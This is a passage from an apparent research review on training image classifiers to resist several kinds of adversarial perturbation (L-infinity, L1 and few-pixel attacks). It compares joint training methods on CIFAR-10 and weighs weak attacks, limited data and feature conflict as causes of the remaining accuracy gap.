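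In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy lost to joint training more cleanly at the usual budgets, by training the same network on L-infinity, on L1 and on both. With the standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, joint training lowered L-infinity accuracy from 45.8% to 40.8% and L1 accuracy from 53.1% to 52.2%. Accuracy against the union was 40.4%, 5.4 points below the limit of 45.8%. Clean accuracy was 79.2%, slightly above the L-infinity specialist's 78.6% but well below the L1 specialist's 84.1%.

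Reports also differ in what they call union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of the accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks. This average can be high even if one of the two is low, and it leaves out L1.

### Jointly trained networks under few-pixel attacks

"Multi-norm" robustness nearly always means robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Maini and colleagues chose L1 over L0 because an L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can make any change that an L0 attacker limited to 10 coordinates can. But that argument holds only when the budgets are equal, and the usual L1 budget of 12 excludes most 20-pixel changes.

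Croce and Hein ran one few-pixel test as part of a study of attacks they had not used in training. They attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks with Sparse-RS, which could change 18 pixels in each of 1,000 images. The L-infinity column gives averages over several training runs.

| Training | L-infinity, 8/255 | 18 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 52.0% | 7.3% |
| L1 | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| "Max" | 48.4% | 35.1% |
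| MSD | 48.0% | 36.9% |
| E-AT | 46.6% | 39.5% |

E-AT loses 5.4 points of L-infinity accuracy but gains 32 points under the few-pixel attack and nearly matches the L1 specialist. This is the most direct evidence that one CIFAR-10 network can be substantially robust to both kinds of change.

The few-pixel accuracy figures are probably too high. The stronger Sparse-AutoAttack left two smaller L1-trained networks with about 17% accuracy at 20 pixels, and it might lower E-AT's 39.5% too. The L-infinity specialist's accuracy can't fall nearly as far, so the 32-point gain could shrink.

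None of the joint methods above trains on L0 changes. E-AT would be easy to extend, since it needs only one attack per batch and could alternate between PGD and Sparse-PGD. MSD would be harder to adapt, because projecting a dense perturbation onto 20 pixels erases nearly all of it. A network trained on Sparse-PGD alone keeps 58.0% accuracy against the gradient-guided search at 20 pixels, so adding Sparse-PGD to joint training may raise accuracy well above E-AT's. It is not known how much this would reduce L-infinity accuracy.

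### Why joint training still costs accuracy

The simplest explanation is weak training attacks, which account for much of the poor early results. Replacing the L1 attack and the training recipe raised the L1 specialist from 7.9% to 59.5%, and retraining raised "max" from 34.9% to 44.0%. A better attack would not remove a real conflict between features. Training choices unrelated to the norms also matter. Yan and colleagues got 36.5% against the union with the optimizer AdamW and 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent. Still, a gap of four to six points remains when both the specialists and the joint networks train on strong attacks, so weak attacks are unlikely to be the full explanation.

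Good evidence also suggests that the networks have too little data. Tramèr and Boneh report that both of their joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, compared with about 60% under attack on new ones, so the networks had enough capacity to fit the training set but failed to generalize. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the joint network's accuracy against the union fell from 40.4% at its best checkpoint to 35.1% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose. The L-infinity specialist also overfitted, but its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by only 4.1 points, so the gap between the two networks widened.

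Extra data hasn't yet closed the gap, however. Additional training images raised a WideResNet-28-10 specialist's accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 52.0% to 62.9%. Joint training gained far less. The same architecture scored 47.4% against the union with "max" training and no extra images, and 50.1% when the network trained with extra images was fine-tuned with E-AT. The comparison is unfair to joint training, because the three epochs of fine-tuning used only part of the extra data.

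There is weaker evidence that limited capacity causes the gap. Moving from the PreAct ResNet-18 to the WideResNet-28-10 raised the best union accuracy by 3.4 points and the L-infinity specialist's accuracy by 3.9, so the gap between them stayed about the same. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to suitable experts within a larger model, and beats MSD by 18.2% to 15.2% on CIFAR-100 and by 39.7% to 35.8% on ImageNet-100. Its advantage could come from the added capacity or from letting different experts handle different images, which would also help if conflicting features were the cause.

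The main evidence for a conflict between features is that the gap persists and that robustness to one norm falls when training drops it. Fine-tuning the WideResNet-70-16 on L1 attacks alone raised its L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2% but cut its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. Tramèr and Boneh also suspect that their networks memorised the training images because the networks couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If they are right, the perfect training accuracy results from the conflict rather than from a shortage of data.

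But the fine-tuning results suggest that the conflict isn't severe. An L-infinity-trained network is a much better starting point for joint training than an ordinary network, and it loses only about four points of L-infinity accuracy in the process. It would probably be a poor starting point if L1 robustness required features that L-infinity training had discarded. The features that resist dense noise seem largely compatible with those that resist L1 changes, even though L-infinity training alone doesn't make a network use them against L1 changes.

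Weak attacks probably caused most of the original gap. Limited data is the most likely main cause of what remains, but a mild conflict between robustness to the two kinds of change could account for some of it. Training specialists and joint networks from scratch on the same growing supply of generated images could separate these two causes. The gap should shrink towards zero if the cause is a shortage of data, but level off if there is a conflict.
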